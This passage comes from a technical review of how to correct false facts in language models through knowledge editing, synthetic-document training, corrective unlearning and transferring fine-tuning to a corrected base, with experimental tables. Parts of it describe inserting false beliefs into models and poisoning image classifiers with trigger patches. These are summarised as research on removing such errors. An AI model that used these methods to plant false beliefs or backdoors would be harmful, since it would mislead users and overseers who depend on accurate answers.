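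Synthetic-document training passed most of the tests. Models usually kept the new fact when challenged, and longer reasoning made almost no difference. In a stricter experiment with a smaller model, probes could not distinguish the most plausible inserted facts from true ones. These included every fact about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events.

Facts that contradicted basic knowledge were much harder to insert. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answers predicted success fairly well, with an r² of almost 0.6 for most tests, where 1 would be perfect prediction. A two-year minimum for keeping records should therefore be fairly easy to insert,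 since it is about as plausible as a one-year minimum.

It typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents to instill the new fact. Using many kinds of document hardly affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved answers to indirect ones. This fits PropMEND's results, in which training on a fact's consequences helped far more than training on paraphrases.

Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent authority of the sources made little difference, whether the documents named invented people and institutions, real and respected ones, or none at all. A developer who trains a model on a few copies of the corrigendum therefore can't count on its official status to outweigh many copies of the uncorrected directive.

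### Harder tests

Editing methods often score above 95% on direct questions. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this success comes from easy tests. They took 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and edited models to correct their wrong answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. FT-M fine-tunes only part of the model, while GRACE and WISE store edits in added memory modules.

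| Method | Usual test, one edit | Realistic test, one edit | Realistic test, after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% |

The usual test gives the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether it predicts each next token. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model is given "Wilhelm Conrad" before it has to produce the surname, even if its own answer would have begun differently. The test also stops the model at the length of the correct answer. In the realistic test, the model generates its own answer until it stops on its own, and another model grades the whole text.

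Much of the difference comes from whether the answer stops at the right point. In a smaller experiment, ROME scored 95.4% when the program cut off each answer at the correct length and 47.8% when it did not. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. This is a fault in an assistant, but it does not mean the edit failed to insert the fact. Adding task instructions to the prompt narrowed the gap, with scores of 78.3% and 55.6% respectively, and a program that cut answers after the first sentence might narrow it further.

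The collapse after 1,000 edits also depends on how a developer makes them. Yang and colleagues edited one fact at a time, and later edits damaged earlier ones. Liu, Xu and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and protected earlier edits when making each new batch. On the counterfactual dataset, Llama 3 edited with MEMIT gave the new answer 98.2% of the time. Their test required an exact match with the new answer's tokens and did not judge a complete reply, so this result addresses only part of the criticism.

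### Negations and retractions

Liu, Xu and colleagues think that editing may only create a link between a name and an answer, without changing the fact itself. They tested this by adding "not" to prompts. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of the actor Danielle Darrieux, a model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". On three of four datasets, Llama 3 gave the edited answer to negated prompts 52% to 89% of the time.

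On the fourth dataset, this happened only 4% to 8% of the time, although direct edits also worked less often there (65% to 78%). These figures do not support the paper's claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. The main results also omit unedited models, which may ignore "not" too, so they do not show how much of the problem comes from editing.

A second test used true-or-false questions about the edited statement. After being edited with MEMIT, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 gave the new answer to 93.4% of direct questions on the counterfactual dataset, but got only 37.3% of the true-or-false questions right. An audit that used only direct questions would have missed most of these failures.

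In the experiment most relevant to corrections, Liu, Xu and colleagues edited models with negative statements, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", and then asked the ordinary question. Llama 3 gave the denied answer 34% to 92% of the time, depending on the method and dataset. These methods need the right value as their target, but some corrections are retractions that give no new value. If the company tried to edit in "The minimum period is not one year", it could strengthen the answer it wanted to remove.

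### Inserting false facts and correcting errors

Most of these experiments insert a false fact into a model that knows the true one, which is the reverse of a correction. Researchers do this partly so they can be sure that the new answer came from the edit. CounterFact, a standard benchmark, uses deliberately unlikely changes, such as moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Half the edits in RippleEdits and all the inserted facts in the main tests of *Believe It or Not* are also false.

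Tests with false facts might underestimate how well corrections spread, because a false fact conflicts with many true ones in the model's weights, while a correction may agree with facts already stored there. For example, inserting "two years" could be easier because the English directive gives the same period.

The available comparison does not support this for direct questions. In the realistic test, single edits succeeded on average 55.7% of the time for the false facts in CounterFact, but only 38.9% for the true answers in Yang and colleagues' own dataset. The two sets of questions differ in difficulty and subject, so the gap does not show that true facts are harder to insert. Still, methods can fail often even when they replace a model's error with the right answer.

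Typical ripple tests also differ from real corrections in their dependent facts. In the tests, the model starts with correct dependent facts, and the edit should make them agree with a falsehood. In a real correction, the dependent facts that need to change are wrong, and the model may have learned some of them separately, for instance from a trade handbook based on the old text. A closer test would train one model on the uncorrected directive and the handbook, and another on corrected versions of both. The researcher would then edit only the retention period in the first model and compare the two models' answers about particular records and dates.

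## Experiments on unlearning used for correction

Knowledge editing starts from a statement of the new fact. A developer may instead start from a batch of wrong training records, without knowing how many more there are. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) defined the problem of removing the effect of all the wrong records from a trained model, including those the developer hasn't found.

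### When only some of the errors are known

Let W be the wrong records in the training data S, and let F be the ones the developer has found. The share found is

γ = |F| / |W|.

Goel and colleagues write α for this share. Retraining from scratch without the found records gives B(S without F), but the developer wants B(S without W). The two are the same only if γ = 1.

Suppose a collection of 100,000 texts on transport law contains 1,000 that wrongly give the one-year minimum, and a search for "au moins un an" finds 600 of them, so γ is 0.6. Retraining without those 600 lowers the share of wrong texts from 1% to about 0.4%, and the new model learns the error from the other 400. The retrained model would be a perfect result if the 600 were personal records that people wanted deleted, but for a correction it may be no improvement. Sharded retraining with SISA has the same limit, because it also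 trains on whatever the developer leaves in.

Goel and colleagues assume that the wrong records a developer finds are a random sample of all the wrong records. A developer could get such a sample by checking a random part of the data by hand. A phrase search gives a biased sample, because the 400 texts it misses would mostly express the error in different wording, such as in worked examples with dates.

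### Experiments with image classifiers

Goel and colleagues planted two kinds of error in image datasets. In the poisoning test, they added a small white patch to some images and changed their labels to a single category, so that the model learned to assign that category to any image with the patch. In the confusion test, they swapped the labels on half the images in two similar categories, such as cats and dogs. They then measured how often the corrected model gave the right label to new images of the affected kind, so replacing the planted label with another wrong one did not count as a success.

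In one experiment, 500 training images (1% of the data) were poisoned, and γ, the fraction of those images that was found, was varied from 0.1 to 1. Retraining without the found images brought no improvement when γ was below 0.8. Even at 0.8, the 100 poisoned images that remained were enough to preserve the poisoning's effect. In the confusion test, retraining helped steadily more as γ rose.

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter far more to the identified records than to the rest of the data. At γ = 0.1, it removed the effect of the poisoning using only 50 identified images, but on a dataset with 10 categories it also lowered accuracy on unaffected images by 8.9 percentage points. It did not correct the effect of the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues think this is because the link between patch and label depends on a few weights, while the confusion of cats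 with dogs is spread over many. In the poisoning test, some weights were about 800 times as important to the identified images as to the others, while the highest ratio in the confusion test was below 200.

A test on medical scans is more relevant to factual corrections. SCRUB, which pushes the model away from its old answers on the found records, did poorly on poisoned images at low γ. It did much better on the scans because they had only two possible labels, so moving away from the wrong label meant moving toward the right one. The haulier's question has many possible answers, and a model that moves away from "one year" could end up at six months or five years.

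### Why some errors come back

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) explains these results by how much the wrong records have in common. Poisoned images all share the patch and the label, so a few undetected ones are enough for the model to relearn the pattern. Random labelling errors have no shared pattern, so each one that remains does little harm beyond its own image.

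By this reasoning, a thousand copies of the same wrong retention period should behave like poisoned images, and retraining without 600 of them may change nothing. A thousand unrelated misprints in different laws should behave more like random labelling errors, so finding 600 would fix most of those and leave the other 400. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports a related result, that an image's influence persisted after unlearning when similar images stayed in the training data.

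Many methods finish by training on the remaining data, which repairs damage to the model but also teaches it the undiscovered errors again. Methods that use only the errors already found avoid this but lose some accuracy. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) reduced the average loss for poisoned data from 5.68 to 1.41 percentage points with a modified form of SSD. But the method relies on the error being confined to a small set of weights, and it badly damages the model when the error is more widely spread.

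REM, the newer method from Schoepf and colleagues, accepts that the model will learn the remaining errors again and tries to control where. The developer:

1. adds new, untrained neurons to the network;
2. makes the original part of the network forget the found errors, without using any other data;
3. trains the enlarged network on all the data, sending every found error through the same group of new neurons;
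4. deletes the new neurons.

The third step routes the error through that group of neurons, and undiscovered records with the same pattern tend to be routed there too. In a poisoning run with γ = 0.5, the model assigned the attacker's label to around 10% of poisoned images, down from 99%. With 10 categories, 10% is chance level.

The table gives averages over three kinds of error and ten values of γ, with 1,000 wrong images each time. Gradient ascent trains the model in reverse, making the found labels less probable.

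| Method | Wrong images now labelled correctly | Accuracy on new, unaffected images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Retraining without the found images | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

REM's lead over gradient ascent was smaller with a different network and dataset. The product of the two measures was 73.3% for REM and 67.1% for gradient ascent, compared with 73.4% and 55.5% in the experiment above.

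### Correcting a model with less information

Some methods work without any of the wrong records. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes RELOAD, which uses the total gradient over the training data, saved at the end of training. Subtracting the gradient for the remaining records from this total gives the gradient for the removed ones, even if the developer has already deleted them. RELOAD takes one step along that gradient to raise the loss on the removed records. It then resets the weights most closely tied to those records and trains the model on the remaining ones.

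RELOAD restored high accuracy even when only 10 of the 100 poisoned training images had been identified (γ = 0.1). Its last step includes training on the other 90, so it might do less well when errors are more numerous or harder to remove.

Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, go further and assume that the developer has no training data at all, only the model and an idea of what kind of error it learned. The developer puts the same kind of error into a small set of new examples and trains the model on them briefly, which makes the problem worse. If this changes the weights from θ to θ + τ, the corrected weights are

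θ − ατ,

where α is a number that sets how far to go in the opposite direction. For an image classifier trained with 40% random labels, this raised accuracy from 76.2% to 95.5%, close to the 98.5% of a model trained only on the correctly labelled images.

On a real dataset of clothing photographs with many wrong labels, the gain was smaller, from 66.4% to 69.3%. Ordinary training on 1,000 correctly labelled photographs reached 71.6%. Correct values, when available, can therefore help more than a good model of the error. Correct values did not help against poisoning, because training on images without the patch did not make the model unlearn its response to the patch.

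### Making an answer less probable

Unlearning in language models usually works on questions and answers. Let F now be a set of questions with the answers the model should forget, and R a set with answers it should keep. In Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

E_F[log p_θ(a|q)] − λ E_R[log p_θ(a|q)].

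Here p_θ(a|q) is the probability that the model gives answer a to question q, and E is the average over a set. The first term falls as the unwanted answers become less probable. The second term, weighted by λ, falls as the answers worth keeping become more probable.

Gradient difference pursues both goals directly. If L_F and L_R are the ordinary training losses on the two sets, each step changes the weights by

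η (w_F ∇L_F − w_R ∇L_R),

where η is the step size and w_F and w_R set the balance. The model thus trains in reverse on F and normally on R.

The logarithm of a probability, log p, has no lower limit. If the probability of "one year" falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, log p falls by 4.6, and the next hundredfold drop lowers it by another 4.6. Training can therefore keep lowering the probability of an answer that the model would never give anyway, and can damage other answers in the process.

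Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push weaken as the answer disappears. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. The loss can be written as

(2/β) E_F[log(1 + rᵝ)],

where β is a constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its push on each answer is 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ) times that of gradient ascent. At the start r is 1 and the two are equal. With β = 0.3, the value that Paul and colleagues used, the push drops to 40% of gradient ascent's once the answer is 100 times less probable, and to 12% once it is 10,000 times less probable. REM uses a version of NPO for its second step. For language models, developers often add the term for R, as Paul and colleagues did in the NPO results below.

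### SciUnlearn

Paul and colleagues built the SciUnlearn benchmark to test whether unlearning removes a scientific claim or only the answers to particular questions about it. They took papers from Dolma, a public text collection used to train the OLMo models, and had GPT-5 extract one to five claims from each. One subset has 141 claims from 91 papers that journals later retracted. The others cover computer science and medicine.

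For each claim, GPT-5 wrote up to eight questions, two in each of four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and judging whether a reason explains an assertion. Paul and colleagues kept the questions that OLMo could answer and divided them into two sets with different wording. They had OLMo unlearn one set and tested it on both. If unlearning removes the claim itself, accuracy should fall on both sets. They also asked about the papers' other contents and about claims from papers they cite, which the model should still know.

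The table shows exact-match accuracy on the retracted subset for OLMo (7 billion weights) and Llama 3 (8 billion). MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model and method | Set unlearned | Set 1 | Set 2 | Cited papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, before unlearning | None | 87.9% | 84.6% | 87.3% | 58.8% |
| OLMo, gradient difference | 1 | 44.6% | 78.5% | 86.3% | 58.9% |
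| OLMo, gradient difference | 2 | 54.9% | 44.1% | 68.3% | 56.0% |
| OLMo, NPO | 1 | 62.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo, NPO | 2 | 85.6% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama, before unlearning | None | 84.6% | 76.2% | 83.7% | 64.8% |
| Llama, gradient difference | 1 | 67.9% | 75.4% | 85.0% | 64.7% |
| Llama, gradient difference | 2 | 80.3% | 59.2% | 87.0% | 63.4% |
| Llama, NPO | 1 | 33.1% | 12.8% | 66.2% | 51.1% |
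| Llama, NPO | 2 | 44.4% | 1.8% | 80.8% | 56.4% |

Unlearning set 1 by gradient difference lowered OLMo's accuracy by 43 points on that set but by only 6 on the differently worded questions. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress particular wordings. Similarly, models changed by knowledge editing often fail on questions that differ from the one used for the edit.

The result of the reverse run is less clear. After unlearning set 2, OLMo also lost 33 points on set 1. It lost 19 points on the cited papers too, so part of the drop on set 1 is general damage. A more lenient score that gives credit for shared words fell by only 12 points on set 1, which suggests that some answers changed more in wording than in content.

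In the Llama runs with NPO, forgetting did carry over from set 1 to set 2, where accuracy fell from 76.2% to 12.8%. But general ability also fell, by almost 14 points on MMLU, and accuracy ended up lower on set 2 than on set 1, which Llama had been trained to forget. These results are hard to explain as the clean removal of a claim. The medical subset gave a similar result, but on computer science papers, accuracy on set 2 rose after Llama unlearned set 1.

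The question formats may also distort the comparison. After unlearning set 1 by gradient difference on computer science papers, OLMo missed 68 of the 101 true-or-false questions in that set and none of the 101 in set 2. In Paul and colleagues' sample questions, the two true-or-false questions about a claim have opposite answers. If set 1 contains mostly true statements and set 2 mostly false ones, a model that had learned to answer "false" would produce this pattern without forgetting any claim.

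It is also uncertain whether the models had learned the claims from the papers. OLMo assigned much higher probabilities to the benchmark's answers than to answers about papers from 2025, which were not in its training data. But the benchmark includes only questions that OLMo could answer, and this selection alone would raise the probabilities.

Forgetting spread to both sets more often for papers with few citations. Paul and colleagues suggest that other texts repeat the claims of well-known papers, so the model has more than one source for them. If so, the most repeated retracted claims would be the hardest to remove.

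### What removal leaves undone

SciUnlearn counts a wrong answer as successful forgetting. In Paul and colleagues' published true-or-false examples, models answered "false" to statements they had previously called true, after unlearning with any of five methods. This is a poor way to handle a retraction. A journal that retracts a paper withdraws support for its claims, which may still be true. A researcher who asks about such a claim needs to be told that the paper was retracted, and a model that has forgotten the claim cannot tell them.

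*RESTOR* (2024) trained language models on false facts, then tested whether unlearning those facts brought back the right ones. After gradient ascent or a related method, the models dropped the false answers but often gave new wrong ones. NPO restored the original accuracy. These models had learned the right answers before the false ones, whereas a model that had only ever learned the error would have no right answer to recover.

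A developer who knows the right value can add it to the objective:

E_F[log p_θ(wrong|q)] − μ E_F[log p_θ(right|q)] − λ E_R[log p_θ(a|q)].

For the haulier's question, the first term lowers the probability of "one year", the second raises that of "two years", and the third protects other answers. The second term makes unlearning a form of knowledge editing, which Goel and colleagues also suggest when someone can supply the right labels. It requires the developer to write the right answer for every question in F, including the one about destroying records in March 2026.

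### Replacing a document in search results

Researchers have tested an objective with all three parts on search models, which score how well each document answers a query. In *Neural Corrective Machine Unranking*, Hou, Finke and Cosma (2024) train such a model to replace a document in its results with a chosen substitute, a task they call corrective unranking.

Their method, CuRD, starts with a copy of the search model and uses the original's scores as targets. Let f be the original's score for a query and document, and g the copy's. For a document d that should disappear, a substitute d\* and a low score s taken from irrelevant documents, the loss for each query is

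max(0, g(d) − s) + max(0, f(d) − g(d\*)).

If the old document scores 9, the substitute 3 and the lowest-scoring irrelevant document 1, training continues until the old document scores 1 or less and the substitute 9 or more. Further loss terms penalise the copy if the scores of other relevant documents fall or those of irrelevant documents rise.

Hou and colleagues tested four search models on two datasets, replacing 10% of the relevant query-document pairs. They measured forgetting by the reciprocal of the old document's rank, so 1 means first place and 0.1 means tenth. When they removed documents for every query, CuRD lowered this to 0.04, or roughly 25th place among about 100 documents. They also scored how closely the substitute took over the old rank, and CuRD averaged 0.93, where 1 is perfect. On new queries, CuRD did about as well as retraining (0.46 against 0.47) in less than half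 the time. Amnesiac unlearning, which trains the model to rank irrelevant documents above the unwanted ones, pushed the old documents down further but scored only 0.74 for the substitutes.

CuRD was also better than full retraining at removing the old documents. A retrained search model can still rank an old document highly because its text matches the query, even if no training example labels it relevant. This would be correct behaviour under the rebuild standard, but someone correcting search results doesn't want it.

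Hou and colleagues chose the substitutes at random from documents irrelevant to the query. In a real correction, the substitute is nearly identical to the original. The company in Lille would need its search model to give a low score to a page that says "un an" and a high score to the same page with "deux ans". The experiments don't show whether CuRD could separate two such similar texts. If nobody needs the old page, deleting it from the vector store is simpler. Unranking would be more useful if the company kept the old text for lawyers with questions about 2003 but wanted hauliers to get the corrected one.

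## Experiments on fine-tuned models

The company in Lille runs a fine-tuned model, so a correction to the base model has to reach the fine-tuned one too. If the developer corrects the base first, the company can fine-tune the corrected version, but fine-tuning may erase the correction. If the company has already fine-tuned the old base, its model keeps the old weights until someone changes them.

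### Fine-tuning an edited model

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, fine-tuned them and checked which edits still worked. Their 254 configurations included 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits and three kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains pairs of small matrices, adding the product of each pair to a large weight matrix. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that also adjusts the scale of the weights. The main training data were commonsense questions unrelated to the edits.

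The table gives the share of edits that worked in tests with 1,000 edits on zsRE, a question-answering dataset. DoRA's results were within about three percentage points of LoRA's.

| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
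| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Full fine-tuning erased the most edits on average, but its effect depended on the model. It erased almost none in GPT-J and about three quarters or more in Llama 2. Losses usually grew with the number of edits. In GPT-J edited with MEMIT, LoRA fine-tuning lowered the edit success rate from 99.1% to 88.8% with 100 edits and from 96.6% to 66.5% with 10,000.

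The paper's best-known figure comes from GPT-J, where fine-tuning with LoRA after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits erased 25.27% of the successful edits. But the overall success rate in the same test fell from 89.8% to 50.0%, which would mean that at least 44% of the successful edits failed. The two measures probably treat partly correct answers differently, and the 25.27% figure may understate the loss.

More edits also failed when Cheng and colleagues repeated some tests with different training data, HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. With 100 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, 75.6% worked after this training, compared with 89.9% after training on commonsense questions. The company's library of transport law is also full of facts, and it may still contain the uncorrected directive. If it does, fine-tuning would directly teach the model the old value, which is a harder test than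 any in the study.

### Why AlphaEdit's edits fade more

Fine-tuning usually removed a larger share of AlphaEdit's edits than of MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaEdit protects other facts by restricting each change to directions that their keys do not use. The model's answers to ordinary questions hardly depend on these directions, so fine-tuning can change the weights along them without increasing its loss.

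They did not test this explanation, and it may be incomplete. In plain gradient descent, training on text whose keys do not use these directions would not change how the weights act on them either. LoRA can still change this, because one of its two tables starts from random numbers. Another possibility is that fine-tuning changes earlier layers and so shifts the edited fact's key. AlphaEdit acts only on the part of the key that lies in the unprotected directions. If that part has length 0.1 and the value has to move by 1, the edit must multiply it by 10, so a shift of 0.05 in that part could undo half the edit.

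AlphaEdit can be the better choice even when it loses more edits than MEMIT. On GPT-2 XL, it scored higher than MEMIT before LoRA fine-tuning and still led afterward, by 54.5% to 43.5%. After full fine-tuning of the same model, MEMIT was far ahead.

### Why some failed edits later succeed

Fine-tuning sometimes made a failed edit work. One model, edited to give English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, answered "United States" before fine-tuning and "English" afterward. Cheng and colleagues think that edits made in the same batch can block each other. One edit may raise the probability of "English" while another lowers it to promote "Russian". If fine-tuning erases the second edit, the first can take effect.

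This explanation rests on a few examples examined by hand. The new answers were often common words, which the model may favour anyway. Fine-tuning on short questions may also have taught the model to answer a question about language with a language. In either case, a later success does not show that the edit was sound.

### Edited facts and pretrained facts

Fine-tuning can also damage facts that a model learned in pretraining, so the loss of edited facts should be compared with the loss of pretrained ones. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 pretrained facts that the model had known with some confidence. They removed any training text that contained important words from either set. The table shows how many facts Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) still gave correctly after fine-tuning on instructions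 and answers. MALMEN is an editing method similar to MEND.

| Editing method | Edited facts kept | Pretrained facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

MALMEN's edits look as durable as pretrained facts, but fine-tuning damaged the edits more. All the edits worked at first, and some stopped working during fine-tuning. The share of pretrained facts retained had already fallen to about 80% after editing, and fine-tuning hardly lowered it further.

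The ranking also changed with the training data. Wen and Zhang tried web text, film reviews, instructions and short factual statements on GPT-2 XL. ROME and MEMIT kept the fewest edits after training on the first three, but ROME kept the most after training on the factual statements, which had the same format as its edits.

A model that lost an edit rarely went back to its original answer. In one example, ROME changed a model's answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from "Microsoft" to "Apple", with a probability of 99.2%. After two passes through the web text, the most likely answer was "Intel", at 24.7%, followed by "Nokia". If the company's model lost the correction to Article 9(b) in this way, it might answer "five years", and a test that checks only for "one year" would miss the error.

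Wen and Zhang suggest that pretrained facts last longer because the model learned them from many different wordings and stores them across many layers. If so, training on thousands of synthetic documents might produce a more durable correction than a single edit, though neither study tested this.

### Leaving the edited layers alone

If an edit sits in a few layers, a developer could protect it by fine-tuning only the others. Wen and Zhang tried this on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. When they edited layer 1 and then trained only the layers after the 40th, the model kept edited facts about as well as pretrained ones. In another test, they edited layer 10 and trained five layers at a time. The model lost the most edits when those five layers were centred on layer 10. Training only some of the layers is slower and limits what the model can learn.

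Leaving the edited layers alone also seems to have helped somewhat when Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 after 100 AlphaEdit edits, which agrees with Wen and Zhang, although the reported comparison shows the opposite. It gives a success rate of 98% after training all the layers, 72% after training only the unedited layers and 66% after training only the edited ones. The 98% appears to be a mistake, because both it and the corresponding figure for 1,000 edits (90.55%) match the results for GPT-2 XL. The paper's main results for Llama 2 give only 48% to 66% after training all the layers, which is lower than the 72% for training only the unedited ones.

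### Adding the old fine-tuning to a corrected base

Now suppose that the company fine-tuned its model before the developer corrected the base. It could repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base, if it still has the data and can afford the computing time. It could also reuse the old fine-tuning by simple arithmetic. Let B be the old base, F the model fine-tuned from it and B′ the corrected base, each written as a list of weights. The new fine-tuned model is

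F′ = B′ + (F − B).

The difference F − B contains everything that fine-tuning changed. The company has to know exactly which base version it started from, and B′ must have the same architecture. Rearranging the sum gives

F′ = F + (B′ − B),

so adding the old fine-tuning to the corrected base is the same as adding the correction to the old fine-tuned model.

Take a toy model with three weights. It multiplies the first two to get the retention period in years and uses the third to set the style of its answers. The old base is (1, 1, 0), so it answers "one year". The developer corrects it to (2, 1, 0), which gives two years. If fine-tuning changed only the style, from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 5), the sum is

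(2, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 5) = (2, 1, 5).

The new model answers "two years" in the new style. But suppose that fine-tuning produced (2, 0.5, 5) instead. The first two weights still multiply to 1, so nobody would notice a difference in the old model. The sum is now

(2, 1, 0) + (1, −0.5, 5) = (3, 0.5, 5),

and the answer is 1.5 years, which appears in neither version of the directive. The sum is exact for the weights, but the answer depends on how they work together.

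A ROME edit could fail for a similar reason. Here B′ − B is the table Δ, which produces the full change only for the original key k\*. If fine-tuning has changed the model's key for the directive's name, the edit may have only part of its intended effect.

### When the sum works

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of the Llama 3.0 base model from those of its instruction-tuned version and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base model. Each model had 8 billion weights. They tested the result on GSM8K and MATH, which cover mathematics, and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions.

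| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6% | 19.3% | 66.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 base plus the 3.0 difference | 79.8% | 29.9% | 65.1% | 83.3% |
| Official instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 | 86.5% | 50.3% | 72.9% | 80.5% |

The sum transferred the ability to follow instructions without any training, but it scored slightly below the base model on general knowledge (MMLU).

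Lin and colleagues tested when the sum fails, using five checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same mathematics problems and added the resulting weight changes from the earlier four to the last checkpoint.

| Source of the difference | Last checkpoint's score on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 65.5% |
| Step 300,000 of the first training stage | 19.6% |
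| Step 600,000 of the first stage | 17.3% |
| End of the first stage | 70.3% |
| Middle of the second stage | 77.1% |
| Fine-tuning of the last checkpoint itself | 75.5% |

Adding the weight difference from a nearby checkpoint worked as well as new fine-tuning, while adding one from a distant checkpoint ruined the model. Lin and colleagues conclude that this addition works best when the two bases are linearly connected, meaning that models on a straight line between their weights also perform well. A base with one edited fact is probably much closer to the original than these checkpoints are to each other, so the company's model would likely keep its skills.

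Further training repaired even the bad combinations, and the model with the difference from step 300,000 then scored 78.6%. With a corrected base, however, this training would be another round of fine-tuning that could erase the correction.

### Moving an adapter to a new base

Companies often store their fine-tuning as an adapter, a small file of extra weights that a program combines with the base model. With LoRA, loading the old adapter onto a new base adds the old fine-tuning changes to the new base's weights. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports large drops in performance when adapters were moved from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, both with 7 billion weights. The table gives average scores on eight sets of commonsense questions. "Adapter layers" are small extra layers inserted between the model's own.

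| Type | New adapter trained on Qwen2.5 | Old adapter, moved | Old adapter trained with Trans-PEFT, moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 85.1% | 69.1% | 84.3% |
| Adapter layers | 87.1% | 76.8% | 85.8% |
| DoRA | 87.8% | 55.2% | 85.9% |

Moving a LoRA adapter hurt its performance more on some tasks than on others. A moved adapter scored 40.0% on GSM8K, compared with 84.9% for a new one, but it did as well as the new one on HumanEval, a programming test.

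Gu and colleagues compared the two versions' internal activity and found that it differed mostly in the feed-forward blocks and was similar in the attention layers, which relate tokens to each other. Their method, Trans-PEFT, therefore randomly switches off some feed-forward units or a whole feed-forward block during training, so that the adapter relies less on particular units. The moved adapter then performed almost as well as a new one.

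This could help with corrections, because ROME and MEMIT also change feed-forward blocks. An adapter that relies less on what those blocks contain might leave an edited fact intact. But the company would have to use Trans-PEFT when it first trains the adapter. The method also does not work between base models that a developer trained separately from scratch, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3.

### When the developer retrains the base

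Separately trained bases are a problem because two networks can do the same work with their units in a different order. The old fine-tuning might change unit 7, while the matching unit in the new base is number 12. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, reorder the difference before adding it. If π is the reordering, the new model is

F′ = B′ + π(F − B).

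Their program first pairs the attention heads (parallel parts of an attention layer) of the two bases by comparing the heads' singular values, numbers that stay the same when a table's rows or columns are reordered. It then matches the units within each pair of heads. The method needs no training data, and it improved the new base's performance on the fine-tuned tasks in experiments with images and text.

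A corrected base needs this step only if the developer retrained it from a new random start, because an edited base keeps its units in the same order. Full retraining on corrected data comes closest to the rebuild standard for the base, but it also makes the old fine-tuning hardest to reuse.

### Does the corrected fact arrive?

The experiments on Llama, OLMo, Qwen and reordered networks measured performance on tasks such as mathematics and programming, but did not test whether a fact corrected in the base model reached the fine-tuned model. Two other studies come closer to testing this because they added new knowledge to a base model and then asked questions about it.

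*RE-Adapt* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2024) trained base models on news articles from 2020, then added the difference in weights between the original instruction-tuned and base models. The combined models answered questions about the news without the articles in the prompt, and did better than models fine-tuned in the usual ways. Halving both the new knowledge and the instruction difference worked well across models and datasets. Halving the new knowledge could be a problem for a correction, because the old answer might remain more probable than the new one.

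In *DKL*, Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on new documents, such as technical manuals, and added the resulting change to the instruction-tuned model. This is the second form of the sum, with the change scaled by a factor of up to 1. They tested the resulting model in an assistant that also searches the documents. When the search missed the right passage, the share of correct answers rose from 54.17% to 79.26%.

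These results show that facts can reach a fine-tuned model through the sum. But the facts were new, so the models had probably never learned a competing answer. The company's model, by contrast, may have learned "one year" twice, from the base's training data and from its own fine-tuning. The sum can add the correction to the base, but F − B still contains whatever the model learned from the company's own copy of the directive.

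### One edit for several models

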